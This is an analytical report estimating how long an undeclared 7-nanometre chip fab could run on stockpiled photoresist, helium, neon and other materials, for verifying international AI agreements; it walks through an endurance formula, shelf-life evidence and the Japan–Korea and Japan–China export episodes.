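# How long stockpiled materials could keep an undeclared chip fab running

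## What a fab consumes and how its endurance is calculated

A semiconductor fab is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It runs day and night, using up light-sensitive liquids, gases, acids, polishing fluids and machine parts, most of which come from specialised suppliers. The advanced chips used to train and run AI systems come from a small number of fabs, and several proposals for international agreements on AI would have these fabs inspected. A state that planned to cheat on such an agreement might leave one fab off its declaration and run it on materials bought in advance.

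A fab's endurance is the number of months it can run with no new deliveries. An undeclared fab, meaning one that the state has not reported and inspectors do not monitor, would have only its stock to run on if suppliers refused to sell or the state no longer dared to place orders that inspectors could trace.

It is unclear whether anyone could hide such a fab. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a capable fab is too large and complex to build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) judges that building a whole chip supply chain covertly would be very difficult. If the supply chain is harder to hide than the fab, any hidden fab would probably depend on a stockpile, and how long it could run on that stockpile would limit the damage it could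 do.

Analysts' rough estimates of how long fabs could keep running under export controls range from months to years. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that Chinese fabs cut off from all tools with American content, and from servicing for those tools, would be "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, thought that imported machines could take years to fall into disrepair. He expected capacity to fall faster if supplies were cut of photoresists, the light-sensitive liquids that a fab must keep replacing "like ink cartridges for a printer". A fab that has prepared for the cut is a different case. A better estimate requires knowing what the fab uses up.

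### How a chip is made

A chip consists of dozens of stacked, patterned layers, and a fab makes each one with much the same cycle of steps. The *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment for Modernization and Expansion of Existing Semiconductor Fabrication* (2024), which the US standards agency NIST wrote for the federal chip subsidy programme, describes these steps.

Production begins with a clean, polished wafer of very pure silicon. A furnace grows a thin film of silicon dioxide on it, using oxygen or steam. Another machine pours liquid photoresist onto the wafer, then spins the wafer to spread the resist evenly. In the lithography step, a scanner projects ultraviolet light onto the resist through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. The light makes the exposed resist soluble, a developer washes it away, and the resist that remains acts as a stencil. Every pass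 uses up resist and developer, and the scanner's laser uses gas.

Etching cuts the stencilled pattern into the material underneath. Dry etching uses reactive gases, many of them fluorine compounds, and wet etching uses chemical baths. Deposition then adds an insulator or a conductor, often from a gas that breaks down on the wafer and leaves a solid film. The film also builds up on the chamber walls, so the fab has to clean them with another gas, commonly nitrogen trifluoride. Ion implanters shoot atoms such as arsenic or phosphorus into the silicon to change how well it conducts. To make the wiring, machines knock metal atoms off a solid block, called a target, onto the wafer, or plate copper from a bath. Helium cools the backs of the wafers in many of these tools.

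By now the wafer's surface is uneven. Chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP) flattens it by pressing the wafer against a pad in an abrasive liquid called slurry. Acids, solvents and ultrapure water then clean off the residue so the next layer can begin.

A fab consumes large amounts of material because it repeats its operations so many times. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, an advanced logic process has from 600 to more than 1,000 steps, and the number of mask layers rises from 40 or 50 in the older 28-nanometre generation to 80 to 85 at 7 nanometres, a forecast made before the 7-nanometre process was in wide use. Much of the increase comes from multiple patterning. When the features of a chip are too fine for the scanner to print in one exposure, the fab prints them in several, or prints a coarse pattern and multiplies it with extra rounds of deposition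 and etching. A single layer made this way can take 60 operations, each of which uses up stored gas or liquid.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental effects, counts about 300 chemicals in wafer processing alone. The trade body SEMI groups fab materials into silicon wafers, photomasks, photoresists and the liquids used with them, gases, other chemicals, metal targets, and polishing materials. These groups are easier to reason about, but an operator would have to get the full list of chemicals right, because one missing chemical can stop the line.

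### What needs no stockpile

Some of the largest flows into a fab come from the air, the water supply and the grid. NIST puts a modern fab's nitrogen use at up to 50,000 cubic metres an hour, mostly to keep moisture and oxygen away from the wafers. Even as a liquid, a month's supply at that rate would take up roughly 50,000 cubic metres, and nobody stores nitrogen on that scale. Pilgrim and Stockman, two managers at the gas company Linde, explain in *Invisible materials* that almost all fabs using 300 mm wafers have a plant next door that separates nitrogen from air, and keep only several days' worth of liquid in reserve.

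Oxygen often comes from the same kind of plant. Argon makes up just 1 percent of air, so smaller plants often do not extract it. Hydrogen may come by truck or from a generator on the site. A large fab can have equipment to produce all of these gases. Air Liquide's *Dresden* describes three air separation units and two hydrogen units for a German fab that will make 40,000 wafers a month. A hidden fab would need to stock the gases that have to come from outside, including helium, which comes from a few natural gas deposits, and nitrogen trifluoride, silane and hydrogen chloride, which come from chemical plants.

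Ultrapure water is ordinary water that the fab purifies itself. Electricity is a matter for the state's own grid. 3BL Media's *Leading Chipmakers Aim to Make New Fabs More Sustainable* gives roughly one terawatt-hour a year for an advanced fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, which scales down to an average of about 23 megawatts for one a fifth of that size. The true figure for the small fab is probably higher, since air filtering and cooling do not shrink in proportion. (NIST quotes a median of 2.74 terawatt-hours for a sample of 29 fabs, but that looks more like the consumption of companies with several fabs than of single sites.)

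None of this is likely to limit the endurance of a fab that has a government behind it. But the compressors in an air separation plant and the filters in a water plant wear out, so the fab would need a supply of spare parts in place of some materials.

### The reference fab

We can only estimate how many months the stockpiles would last for a specific factory. The reference fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each 300 mm across, and takes three months to finish a wafer. It uses a 7-nanometre-class process without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of technology, not the size of any particular part of the chip.

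The reference fab is meant to be large enough to be worth hiding but small enough to hide. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. The reference fab has a sixth of that 2026 capacity and is a quarter of the size of the plant in Dresden.

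The reference fab's output would still matter. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, a news article about a report by the think tank CSIS, says that 50,000 wafers a month would yield 400,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips if only 20 percent of the chips on each wafer work. The reference fab, at a fifth of that scale, would make 80,000 a month. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports, so the fab's monthly output would be equivalent to about 48,000 H100s. This assumes that the share of working chips stays at 20 percent and that the fab's chips can be supplied with high-bandwidth memory, which other factories make and which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues regard as China's real bottleneck.

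The fab's process is 7-nanometre, the most advanced that a state cut off from the best tools has actually run. EUV scanners print with light of 13.5 nanometres, cost up to nearly $400 million each and come from one Dutch company, ASML, as IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* notes. Few machines would be harder to acquire unnoticed. But 7-nanometre chips can be made without them. Khan points out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced its own 7-nanometre process with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use light of 193 or 248 nanometres. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* recounts how Huawei later sold a phone with 7-nanometre chips from SMIC despite American controls meant to prevent that. A fab without EUV is easier to equip in secret, but it has to use multiple patterning, which takes more resist, gas and slurry for every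 wafer.

### The formula

Take one input, and let S be the stock on the day deliveries stop. Let u be the amount that one wafer uses from start to finish, W the number of wafer starts a month, and r the share of the material that the fab recovers and uses again. Let L be the number of months before the stock becomes too old to use. The input then lasts for T months, where

T = min( S / (u(1 − r)W), L ).

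The fraction gives the stock limit, the month in which the input is used up. L is the age limit, which applies however much is left. The fab's endurance is the smallest T among the inputs it cannot make at home, substitute with something else or do without.

Here are two inputs with invented numbers, at 10,000 wafer starts a month and with no recycling.

| | Etching gas | Coating liquid |
|---|---|---|
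| Stock (S) | 60,000 kg | 24,000 litres |
| Use per wafer (u) | 0.5 kg | 0.1 litre |
| Use per month (uW) | 5,000 kg | 1,000 litres |
| Stock limit | 12 months | 24 months |
| Age limit (L) | 60 months | 6 months |
| Endurance (T) | 12 months | 6 months |

The stock limit determines how long the gas lasts, while the age limit determines how long the liquid does. If the fab can replace neither, it stops after six months with 18,000 litres of unusable liquid still in its store. Buying twice as much liquid beforehand would not have kept it running longer. Recycling half the gas would double the gas's endurance to 24 months, but the fab would still stop after six.

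Slowing production makes the gas last longer but doesn't extend the liquid's shelf life. At 5,000 starts a month, the gas lasts 24 months and supports the same 120,000 wafers as before. The liquid still expires after six months, by which time the fab has started 30,000 wafers instead of 60,000. A fab limited by the size of its stock can therefore run longer at a slower rate without losing total output, while one limited by expiry dates produces the most by running as fast as it can.

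The formula simplifies in at least two ways. First, it assumes that consumption is proportional to the number of wafers, but some consumption continues even when no wafers are being made. Pilgrim and Stockman mention that vacuum pumps need a constant flow of nitrogen even when the tools are idle. If a stockpiled input is also consumed this way, halving production less than doubles how long the stock lasts. Second, the formula assumes that the whole stock is the same age. A state that bought a little every month for two years would hold containers with different expiry dates, and the calculation would have to go through them one by one, oldest first.

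### Wafers still on the line

A fab that runs for nine months may produce finished chips for only part of that time. Each wafer needs resist and gases until its last layers are done, and any wafer left unfinished when those materials run out is unusable.

A wafer's cycle time is the time from its start to its completion. Semiconductor Engineering explains it with Little's law from queueing theory, which states that cycle time equals work in progress divided by the rate of starts. A fab that has 12,000 batches on the line and starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. By the same rule, the reference fab has 30,000 wafers in progress at any moment.

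Three months is a reasonable but rough estimate for this process. Fabs take 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer on average, and the best take 0.8. For 80 to 85 layers, the total ranges from a little over two months to a little over four, and a new process tends to be slow at first. Wafers spend most of that time waiting for machines, so a fab running well below capacity is faster.

Suppose the reference fab has nine months of inputs. A wafer started in month seven would be due in month ten, after the inputs had run out, so the fab can finish only the wafers it starts in about the first six months. The fab loses the same three months however long its inputs last, so the loss matters most when endurance is short. With four months of inputs, it can finish only one month of new wafers, and with less than three months, it can finish none.

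A fab whose line is empty when deliveries stop completes 60,000 wafers from its stockpile. A fab whose line is full also completes the 30,000 wafers in progress, for a total of 90,000.

The six-month estimate is exact when an age limit determines how long the stock lasts, or when the scarce input is used in the final layers. Otherwise it is somewhat low, because once a fab stops starting wafers, it no longer uses material on early layers and can save it for later ones. If every layer uses the input equally, a fab with a full line and careful scheduling can keep starting wafers for about seven and a half months. An upper bound on a fab's output should allow for these extra starts.

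### What a shelf life guarantees

L is the easiest quantity in the formula to get wrong, because people can mistake it for the shelf life on the label. The nominal shelf life is the period for which the supplier guarantees that a material will meet its specification if stored as instructed. A supplier that wants to avoid complaints sets this period short enough that even a poor batch will pass, so most batches are still good on the day they expire, and some may be good for much longer. Poor storage, however, can ruin a material well before its date.

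An ordinary fab has little reason to find out whether old resist still works. It throws the bottle away, because a batch of 25 wafers that has been through two months of processing is worth far more. A fab with no deliveries has no fresh resist, but it can requalify the old bottle by coating or etching test wafers and checking whether the result is good enough. It might also accept a worse result than a commercial manufacturer would. If ageing material cut the share of working chips from 20 percent to 15, the fab would lose a quarter of its output, which is still better than stopping production.

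This is why L needs two values, a nominal life and a longer, less certain usable life. In the invented example, the coating liquid has six months on its label. If it stays usable for twelve, the fab can run for twelve months instead of six. If it stays usable for eighteen, the fab still stops after twelve, because the etching gas runs out. In either case, an inspector who read the label as a date of failure would have expected the fab to stop six months too early.

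## Photoresists: small in volume, quick to age

Photoresist has one of the shortest shelf lives of any material in a fab, usually 6 to 12 months. The reference fab would need only about 1,200 litres a month, so an operator could fit several years' supply into a small cold store, but most of it would expire before the fab used it. How long the stockpile could supply the fab therefore depends on how long the resist keeps working after its expiry date.

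### What is in the bottle

A photoresist is a polymer and a light-sensitive ingredient dissolved in a solvent. In older resists, which print features down to a few tenths of a micrometre, the light-sensitive ingredient is usually a compound called DNQ, which keeps the polymer from dissolving in the developer. Light destroys the DNQ, so the exposed parts wash away.

A 7-nanometre-class process needs finer resists for most of its layers. KrF resists respond to 248-nanometre light and ArF resists to 193-nanometre light, and they are named after the krypton fluoride and argon fluoride in the scanners' lasers. Both rely on chemical amplification. Light releases a little acid from an ingredient called a photoacid generator. When the fab then bakes the wafer, the acid strips protecting groups off the polymer, which makes it soluble. The acid is a catalyst, so one molecule can set off several of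 these reactions, according to *Environmental Stability of 193 nm Single Layer Chemically Amplified Resists* (1999). This keeps exposures short, but it also means a small gain or loss of acid has a large effect on the pattern.

JSR Micro's *Material Safety Data Sheet* (2009) for one ArF resist lists 80 to 95 percent solvent, 5 to 25 percent polymer and 0.1 to 3 percent photoacid generator. Chemically amplified resists also commonly contain a quencher, a base that neutralises stray acid.

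### How resist ages

The ingredients also react slowly in the dark. MicroChemicals' *Storage and Handling of Photoresists and Ancillaries*, a guide from a German supplier, describes how the light-sensitive compound in DNQ resists breaks down over months and years, even at the recommended temperature. Exposed areas then develop more slowly and unexposed areas start to dissolve, so narrow gaps become hard to open. The breakdown also releases nitrogen, which can form bubbles in the film. In thin resists, some of the compound drops out of solution as particles. Filtering removes the particles but doesn't replace the lost compound.

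The resist's viscosity, which determines film thickness, can also drift. Losing 1 percent of the solvent makes the film noticeably thicker, though MicroChemicals estimates that this would take several hundred openings of the bottle. Old resist also darkens, but this has little effect on the result.

Chemically amplified resists can also age when some of the photoacid generator breaks down in storage. The acid it releases attacks the polymer in the bottle much as it would on the wafer, but far more slowly. The quencher neutralises the first traces of acid, but once enough protecting groups have gone, unexposed parts of the film begin to dissolve. How quickly this happens depends partly on how firmly the protecting groups are attached to the polymer. *E-beam application to mask making using new improved KRS resist system* (Bucchignano, Huang and colleagues, 2000), an IBM patent, describes a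 resist with a different protecting group and reports a longer shelf life than earlier resists had. Two ArF resists could therefore have quite different shelf lives.

Published measurements mostly concern resist already on a wafer. In *High precision monitoring of outgassing species in model EUV photoresists*, Lüttgenau, Arata and colleagues (2025) exposed films of a model resist to 193-nanometre light and measured the gas that the polymer gave off during the bake, which indicates how many protecting groups the acid had removed. Films left in room air for an hour between exposure and bake gave off about 10 percent less gas. After 24 hours, the reduction was about 90 percent in room air and about 40 percent under flowing nitrogen. The researchers think that moisture or other substances in the air had disabled the acid. A sealed bottle keeps the air out and should contain very little free acid,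 so these results don't show how long bottled resist lasts.

Resist that is about to expire probably keeps better in the bottle than on wafers that are coated early and stored. Mask makers, who buy plates already coated with resist, have studied the problem. *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists* (Qian, Chan and colleagues, 2002) describes chemically amplified resists as much more sensitive to their surroundings than conventional ones. *Post coat delay effects on chemically amplified resists and storage condition impacts* (Sullivan, Racette and colleagues, 2005) lists delay after coating, storage and airborne contaminants among the things these resists are sensitive to.

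### Why small features are less forgiving

Suppose that ageing makes every printed line 4 nanometres narrower. On a line one micrometre wide, that is an error of 0.4 percent, which is too small to matter. On a 40-nanometre line, about the finest a 193-nanometre scanner can print in a single exposure, it is 10 percent, roughly the most a chip designer can usually allow. Multiple patterning adds to the problem because the first printed line serves as a template for others, so its error carries over to them. Finer lines are also more vulnerable to particles. A 50-nanometre particle that would matter little on a one-micrometre line can bridge the gap between two 40-nanometre lines and cause a short circuit.

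The losses also multiply from layer to layer, so a resist that is nearly as good as new in any single test can still be useless for making a 7-nanometre chip. If old resist ruins 1 percent of the chips each time the fab applies it, and the fab applies it 60 times, 55 percent of the chips survive. If it ruins 5 percent each time, about 5 percent survive. These losses are in addition to whatever the fab loses with fresh resist.

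An expiry date therefore means little unless the process is known. MicroChemicals says that users with very undemanding processes can use resist far beyond its date with no significant effect, while those with narrow tolerances may have to adjust the exposure or development time even before that date.

### What suppliers guarantee

Most published shelf lives are for resists that print coarse features, such as those that university laboratories and sensor makers buy. MicroChemicals' *Overview of the possible critical shelf lifes for photoresists* (2021), a letter to customers about Merck's AZ resists, gives 12 months from production for most and 6 or 9 months for a few. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* gives 12 or 13 months for most of the American supplier's resists. The figures for the high-end resists that a 7-nanometre fab uses come from the press. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored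 to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 3 to 6 months, and Asia Times quotes a pseudonymous Chinese columnist who gives 6 to 12 months for photoresists in general.

The table also includes contrast-enhancing coatings. These are spread over the resist and are not resists themselves, but ShinEtsuMicroSi's *CEM Temperature and Shelf life Requirements* (2004) gives their shelf lives at two temperatures.

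| Material | Features | Nominal shelf life | Storage temperature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Merck AZ resists | Coarse | 12 months | Varies by product | MicroChemicals |
| AZ ECI 3007, 15nXT, IPS-6090, 3DT 102M | Coarse | 9 months | Varies by product | MicroChemicals |
| AZ TFP 650 F5, LNR-003 | Coarse | 6 months | Varies by product | MicroChemicals |
| StructSure resists | Coarse | 13 months (12 for one series) | Not given | Kayaku Advanced Materials |
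| Contrast-enhancing coatings that tolerate cold | Coarse | 3–6 months | 18–24 °C | ShinEtsuMicroSi |
| The same coatings, refrigerated | Coarse | 6–12 months | 2–4 °C | ShinEtsuMicroSi |
| An ArF resist, AM2073J-19 | Fine | Not given | 0–10 °C | JSR Micro |
| "High-end" resists | Fine | 3–6 months (press report) | Not given | TrendForce |
| Photoresists in general | Mixed | 6–12 months (columnist) | Not given | Asia Times |

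Three months is plausible as the shelf life a commercial resist has left on delivery, but hard to believe as its normal shelf life from the date of manufacture. The bottle has to get through quality control, shipping, customs and the fab's own acceptance tests, and a supplier whose product expired that quickly would struggle to sell it abroad. MicroChemicals guarantees its customers only three months on delivery, because the manufacturer makes some products only every four or five months. Kayaku Advanced Materials guarantees six months on its own resists.

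So stockpiled resist has already aged by the time it reaches the fab. A resist with a labeled shelf life of 12 months that took three months to arrive has nine months left, even if it came on the last day before deliveries stopped.

### What refrigeration and testing add

The ShinEtsuMicroSi list suggests that refrigeration can make coatings last two to four times as long. Two of the coatings last three or four months at room temperature and twelve in a refrigerator, and the others that tolerate cold last twice as long when refrigerated. The supplier advises against refrigerating two products. Gains of this size are about what a chemist would expect, since many reactions slow by half when the temperature falls by 10 degrees.

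That gain doesn't apply to an ArF resist's nominal life. JSR Micro already requires storage at 0 to 10 °C, so the shelf life on the label assumes refrigeration. Good cold storage lets the resist last until its expiry date, but a power cut or a warm truck could make it expire sooner.

The fab could gain more time by requalifying old resist on test wafers, where it would check the film's thickness, count particles and find the exposure that gives lines of the right width. A different exposure might correct for a change in sensitivity, but if the resist had grown particles or lost contrast, the operator could do little except move it to a less demanding layer. Suppliers also extend the shelf life of some materials for ordinary customers. Kayaku Advanced Materials offers extensions on eligible products, asking for the lot number of each, and says the chemical company Qnity sometimes extends some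 materials beyond their total shelf life.

There seem to be no public measurements of ArF resist stored in the bottle for a year or two, so any estimate of how long it would stay usable after deliveries stop is a judgement. If the nominal life is 6 to 12 months and the resist is three months old on average when deliveries stop, it has three to nine months of guaranteed life left. Six months is a reasonable nominal value for L. Twelve months is a reasonable guess at the usable life, assuming the operator tests every batch and tolerates somewhat lower yields. An inspector who wants an upper bound should allow for 18 months, in case the state accepts very poor yields.

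The fab could still finish some of the wafers on the line after its ArF resist failed. A chip's finest patterns are in the transistors and the lowest levels of wiring, which the fab makes first. Wafers past those layers would need only coarser resists, which are less affected by age.

### How much room it takes

The figure of 1,200 litres a month assumes that the fab applies resist 60 times to each wafer and uses 2 millilitres each time:

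2 mL × 60 coats × 10,000 wafers = 1,200 litres.

Sixty coats may be too few, since each of the process's 80 to 85 mask layers needs at least one. At 85 coats, consumption rises to 1,700 litres a month. However, most of the 2 millilitres poured for each coat is wasted. A film 100 nanometres thick on a 300 mm wafer contains about 7 microlitres of solid material. If solids make up a tenth of the resist, 0.07 millilitres of liquid would be enough, and the spinning wafer throws off the rest, more than 95 percent of the dose. An operator short of resist could probably reduce the dose, though too little leaves parts of the wafer bare.

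Neither correction changes the conclusion. A year's supply at 1,200 litres a month is 14,400 litres, or 3,600 four-litre bottles, which should fit in one large refrigerated shipping container even with packaging. The liquid is combustible, with a flash point of 42 °C for the JSR product, so the store needs fire precautions, which are ordinary industrial practice. Cost is not an obstacle either. TMTPost's *海外光刻胶涨价潮起，国产验证周期从1-2年缩至6-12月*, a news item from September 2026, reports that a representative of the Chinese chipmaker UNT told a Chinese newspaper that resist accounts for around 1 percent of the company's costs.

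The stock would, however, consist of many different products. Huxiu's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, notes that logic and memory chips need different ArF resists, and that different layers of one chip may too. An operator would have to predict how much of each resist the fab would use, because a surplus of one may not make up for a shortage of another.

### Mixing it later

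An operator might avoid the age limit by storing the ingredients separately and mixing them when needed. Most of the reactions that spoil resist take place between dissolved ingredients, so dry polymer powder and dry photoacid generator should last considerably longer than the mixture if kept cold and dark. The solvent is a common industrial chemical that a state could make or buy in bulk.

The quantities are small as well. Going by JSR Micro's ranges, a year's supply for the reference fab weighs about 15 tonnes, of which 12 to 14 tonnes are solvent. The rest is one to three tonnes of solids, mostly polymer, with 15 to 450 kilograms of photoacid generator. These ingredients are already traded. Mitsubishi Chemical, for example, makes a raw material called Lithomax and supplies it to resist manufacturers, according to Asia Times.

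A chemist can mix a working resist without much difficulty. Lüttgenau and colleagues made theirs from a polymer, a photoacid generator, a quencher and two solvents, and spun it into an even film 17 nanometres thick. But they used it to study chemistry on 100 mm wafers and did not need to print billions of transistors without a fault. A production resist must have the same polymer chain lengths and acid content in every batch, and almost no metal contamination or particles. MicroChemicals warns that even thinning a finished resist can cause some products to form particles quickly and makes others age faster.

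The recipe is a harder problem. JSR Micro keeps confidential which polymer and photoacid generators it uses, and the toxicology section of its data sheet mentions three photoacid generators without giving their proportions. Manufacturers develop high-end resists together with the fabs that use them, and Huxiu credits the Japanese firms with thousands of recipes proven in production. Someone who bought the right ingredients but didn't know the recipe would have to work it out by trial and error on the same production line that needs the resist.

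Then the fab must check that the new resist works in its process. According to a resist company executive in TMTPost's report, Chinese fabs have recently cut basic validation from one or two years to between 6 and 12 months. If a hidden fab began validation only after deliveries stopped, the work could take up the whole usable life of its old resist. The fab would have to finish validation beforehand and keep the process unchanged.

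Separate storage is therefore realistic mainly for a state with its own resist industry. China is building one. Huxiu reports that Nata Opto-electronic is the only Chinese company that commercially supplies batches of immersion ArF resist for 28-nanometre chips, and that customers had approved six of its ArF products by 2025. (Immersion scanners print finer detail by projecting through a film of water, and a 7-nanometre process without EUV uses the same kind of scanner.) Nata's annual resist revenue had only just passed 20 million yuan, under $3 million, in a national market worth $771 million in 2024. yam News' *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Taiwanese opinion piece, says that Chinese manufacturers still import the polymer for ArF resists and the best photoacid generators, though Beijing Kehua now makes its own polymers for KrF resists.

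For such a state, the limit set by photoresist would no longer be 6 or 12 months. It would depend on how long the powders keep and how much powder the state has bought, and there is little public evidence about either.

### South Korea in 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced tighter export controls on South Korea, and in August it removed the country from its list of trusted destinations, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control. The controls required exporters to get individual licences for photoresists, hydrogen fluoride (a cleaning and etching chemical) and fluorinated polyimides, which display makers use. Asia Times reports that supplies to Samsung and SK Hynix tightened immediately and that Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

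The yam News article claims that Samsung, SK Hynix and LG used up their stocks within three months. It gives no source and doesn't separate the three materials, so even if the claim is right, it may not apply to resist. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Asia Times report, which describes tighter supply but mentions no loss of output. Samsung and SK Hynix together held more than 60 percent of the world market for memory chips, so if they had run out of an essential material in the autumn of 2019, the whole electronics industry would have been affected.

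Licensing also differs from a complete cutoff. Japanese firms could still apply to ship, and Korean buyers could look elsewhere. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a government can pressure a chipmaker than of how long a resist stock lasts.

A smaller interruption in 2021 is closer to the case of a fab without deliveries, but the evidence is poor. Shin-Etsu Chemical, short of production capacity, reportedly paused resist deliveries to China. TrendForce repeats a report that the pause reduced efficiency at SMIC by about 20 percent. Asia Times cites a columnist with the pen name Kong Yiji, who gives the same number and adds that Chinese fabs ran out of stock and that the memory maker Yangtze Memory delivered chips late. If this is accurate, commercial fabs held too little resist to cover the pause, though SMIC still kept most of its production going. Neither report gives the length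 of the pause, so the size of the stocks cannot be calculated.

### Japan and China in 2025–26

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might intervene militarily if China used force against Taiwan (Fortune, 2026). Within days, posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist. None of the three sells photoresist, since Canon and Nikon make lithography machines and Mitsubishi Chemical makes the raw material. Asia Times suspected stock speculators, who stood to profit from the story. Shares in one Chinese company, Anhui Guofeng New Materials, rose 46.5 percent in four trading days.

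The rumour that Japan had stopped shipping photoresist to China was reported with more confidence as it spread. In December, Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments*, a Korean report, cited Asia Times as a source for a complete halt and said industry insiders considered the matter settled, though it acknowledged that nobody had announced anything. Huxiu reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary denied the halt on 3 December. TrendForce, citing industry sources, gives a more ordinary explanation, that Shin-Etsu had too little KrF capacity and rationed supplies to its smaller Chinese customers.

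A second wave of posts came in the summer of 2026, this time naming real resist makers (Tokyo Ohka, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm). According to the posts, these companies had refused all new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist and withdrawn their engineers. Some posts also put Chinese fabs' remaining stock at one or two months. Huxiu found no confirmation from the companies or the specialist press.

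The official record contains no ban on resist. Japan's controls of 2023 covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and its draft additions of January 2025 included advanced chip and quantum computing equipment, according to Market Access Map, a trade database. Huxiu states that photoresist was never on the lists. The yam News article relays a blogger's claim that Japan added ArF and EUV resists in November 2025 and stretched licence reviews from 30 days to 90, but it also says that resist isn't on the list of banned goods. Slower licensing without a ban is possible. No official document backs up the claim. (The American control list, as Base's *ECCN 3C002* reproduces it, covers EUV resists and positive resists for wavelengths below 193 nanometres. ArF resist works at 193, so this entry does not reach it.)

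Chinese customs data show no general halt or collapse in imports of Japanese photoresist. Huxiu found that China imported between 1,495 and 1,958 tonnes in each of the first five months of 2026, over 8,900 tonnes in all. The yam News article, also citing Chinese customs, gives 21,100 tonnes for the same months. The totals may differ because they cover different categories.

These totals can't show whether Japan restricted the resists that matter most, because advanced fabs use so little. At the reference fab's rate of use, SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026, 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below, would need 7 to 11 tonnes of resist of all kinds a month. That is about half a percent of the average monthly imports in Huxiu's count. Imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March, so even a complete halt in shipments to SMIC's most advanced lines would not have been noticeable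 in the published total.

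## Helium and neon: gases that never spoil but are hard to hold

Unlike photoresist, which soon expires, helium reacts with almost nothing, so a cylinder filled ten years ago is as good as a new one. But photoresist takes up little room, while helium is bulky as a gas and slowly boils away as a liquid. Neon is just as stable, and the reference fab needs far less of it. Neither gas has an age limit, so how long a stockpile lasts depends only on how much the fab has stored, how much it uses and how much it recovers.

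### What the two gases do

A fab uses helium mainly to carry heat. During etching, a plasma heats the wafer in a near-vacuum, where there is too little air to cool it. The tool therefore feeds a little helium into the gap between the wafer and its holder to carry the heat across. The trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor reports that hundreds of places in a fab use helium. These include load locks, the small chambers through which wafers enter and leave a vacuum tool. Helium also carries the vapours of other chemicals into deposition tools. Because its atoms slip through very small cracks, engineers can find leaks in a vacuum chamber by spraying helium around the outside and testing for it inside.

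Only hydrogen conducts heat as well as helium, and it is far too reactive for most of these jobs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Less Helium In Semiconductor Manufacturing* explains that any practical replacement would cool the wafer more slowly, so the fab might have to lengthen its cooling steps and make fewer wafers. A fab with no deliveries might accept the lower output, but it would have to retune each process for the new gas.

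Neon goes into the lasers of the DUV scanners. In these lasers, an electric discharge briefly binds argon or krypton atoms to fluorine, and the pairs give off ultraviolet light as they break apart. Neon makes up about 96 percent of the gas, according to Cacouris and Rausa, in *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, an account by two managers at the laser maker Cymer. It helps the other atoms to combine but does not react itself. By-products of the discharge build up, so the laser regularly replaces some of its gas. The neon it throws out is unchanged. (Neon alone would not keep the lasers running, since they also need a little fluorine, which is highly reactive.)

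Some lasers also use helium to keep impurities away from their optics. *Gigaphoton Develops Helium-Free Laser Purge Process* (2014) reports that each laser uses 80 to 160 cubic metres of helium a year and describes a way to use nitrogen instead.

### How much the reference fab uses

Nobody seems to publish reliable figures for a fab's helium consumption. A set of web notes called aichemist-vaults gives 5,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month for a fab with EUV scanners and credits the figure to SEMI. In an online exchange, whitequark and be_far discuss a figure of 500,000 cubic metres a year for one advanced TSMC fab, but be_far could never trace that figure to a source, despite having seen many people repeat it.

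National statistics at least show that these figures are the right order of magnitude. The US Geological Survey summary *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) puts world helium production at 190 million cubic metres in 2025. Semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for 17 percent of American use. If the share is similar elsewhere, they use about 32 million cubic metres a year worldwide. Cymer had lasers in more than 150 fabs in 2015, and splitting that volume among 150 fabs gives each about 18,000 cubic metres a month. The true average could be lower, because fibre optics uses part of the total, or higher, because Asia makes more chips than the United States.

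If a fab the size of the one in Dresden, at 40,000 wafers a month, uses 20,000 cubic metres of helium a month, each wafer takes half a cubic metre. At that rate, the reference fab uses 5,000 cubic metres a month, or 60,000 a year. Its actual use could be up to four times as high if a small fab needs nearly as much helium as a large one.

For neon, the best starting point is the number of lasers. The reference fab exposes 10,000 wafers a month about 85 times each, or about 850,000 exposures. A scanner that averages 150 wafers an hour, including stoppages, can make 108,000 exposures a month, so the fab needs eight scanners, or ten to leave some spare capacity.

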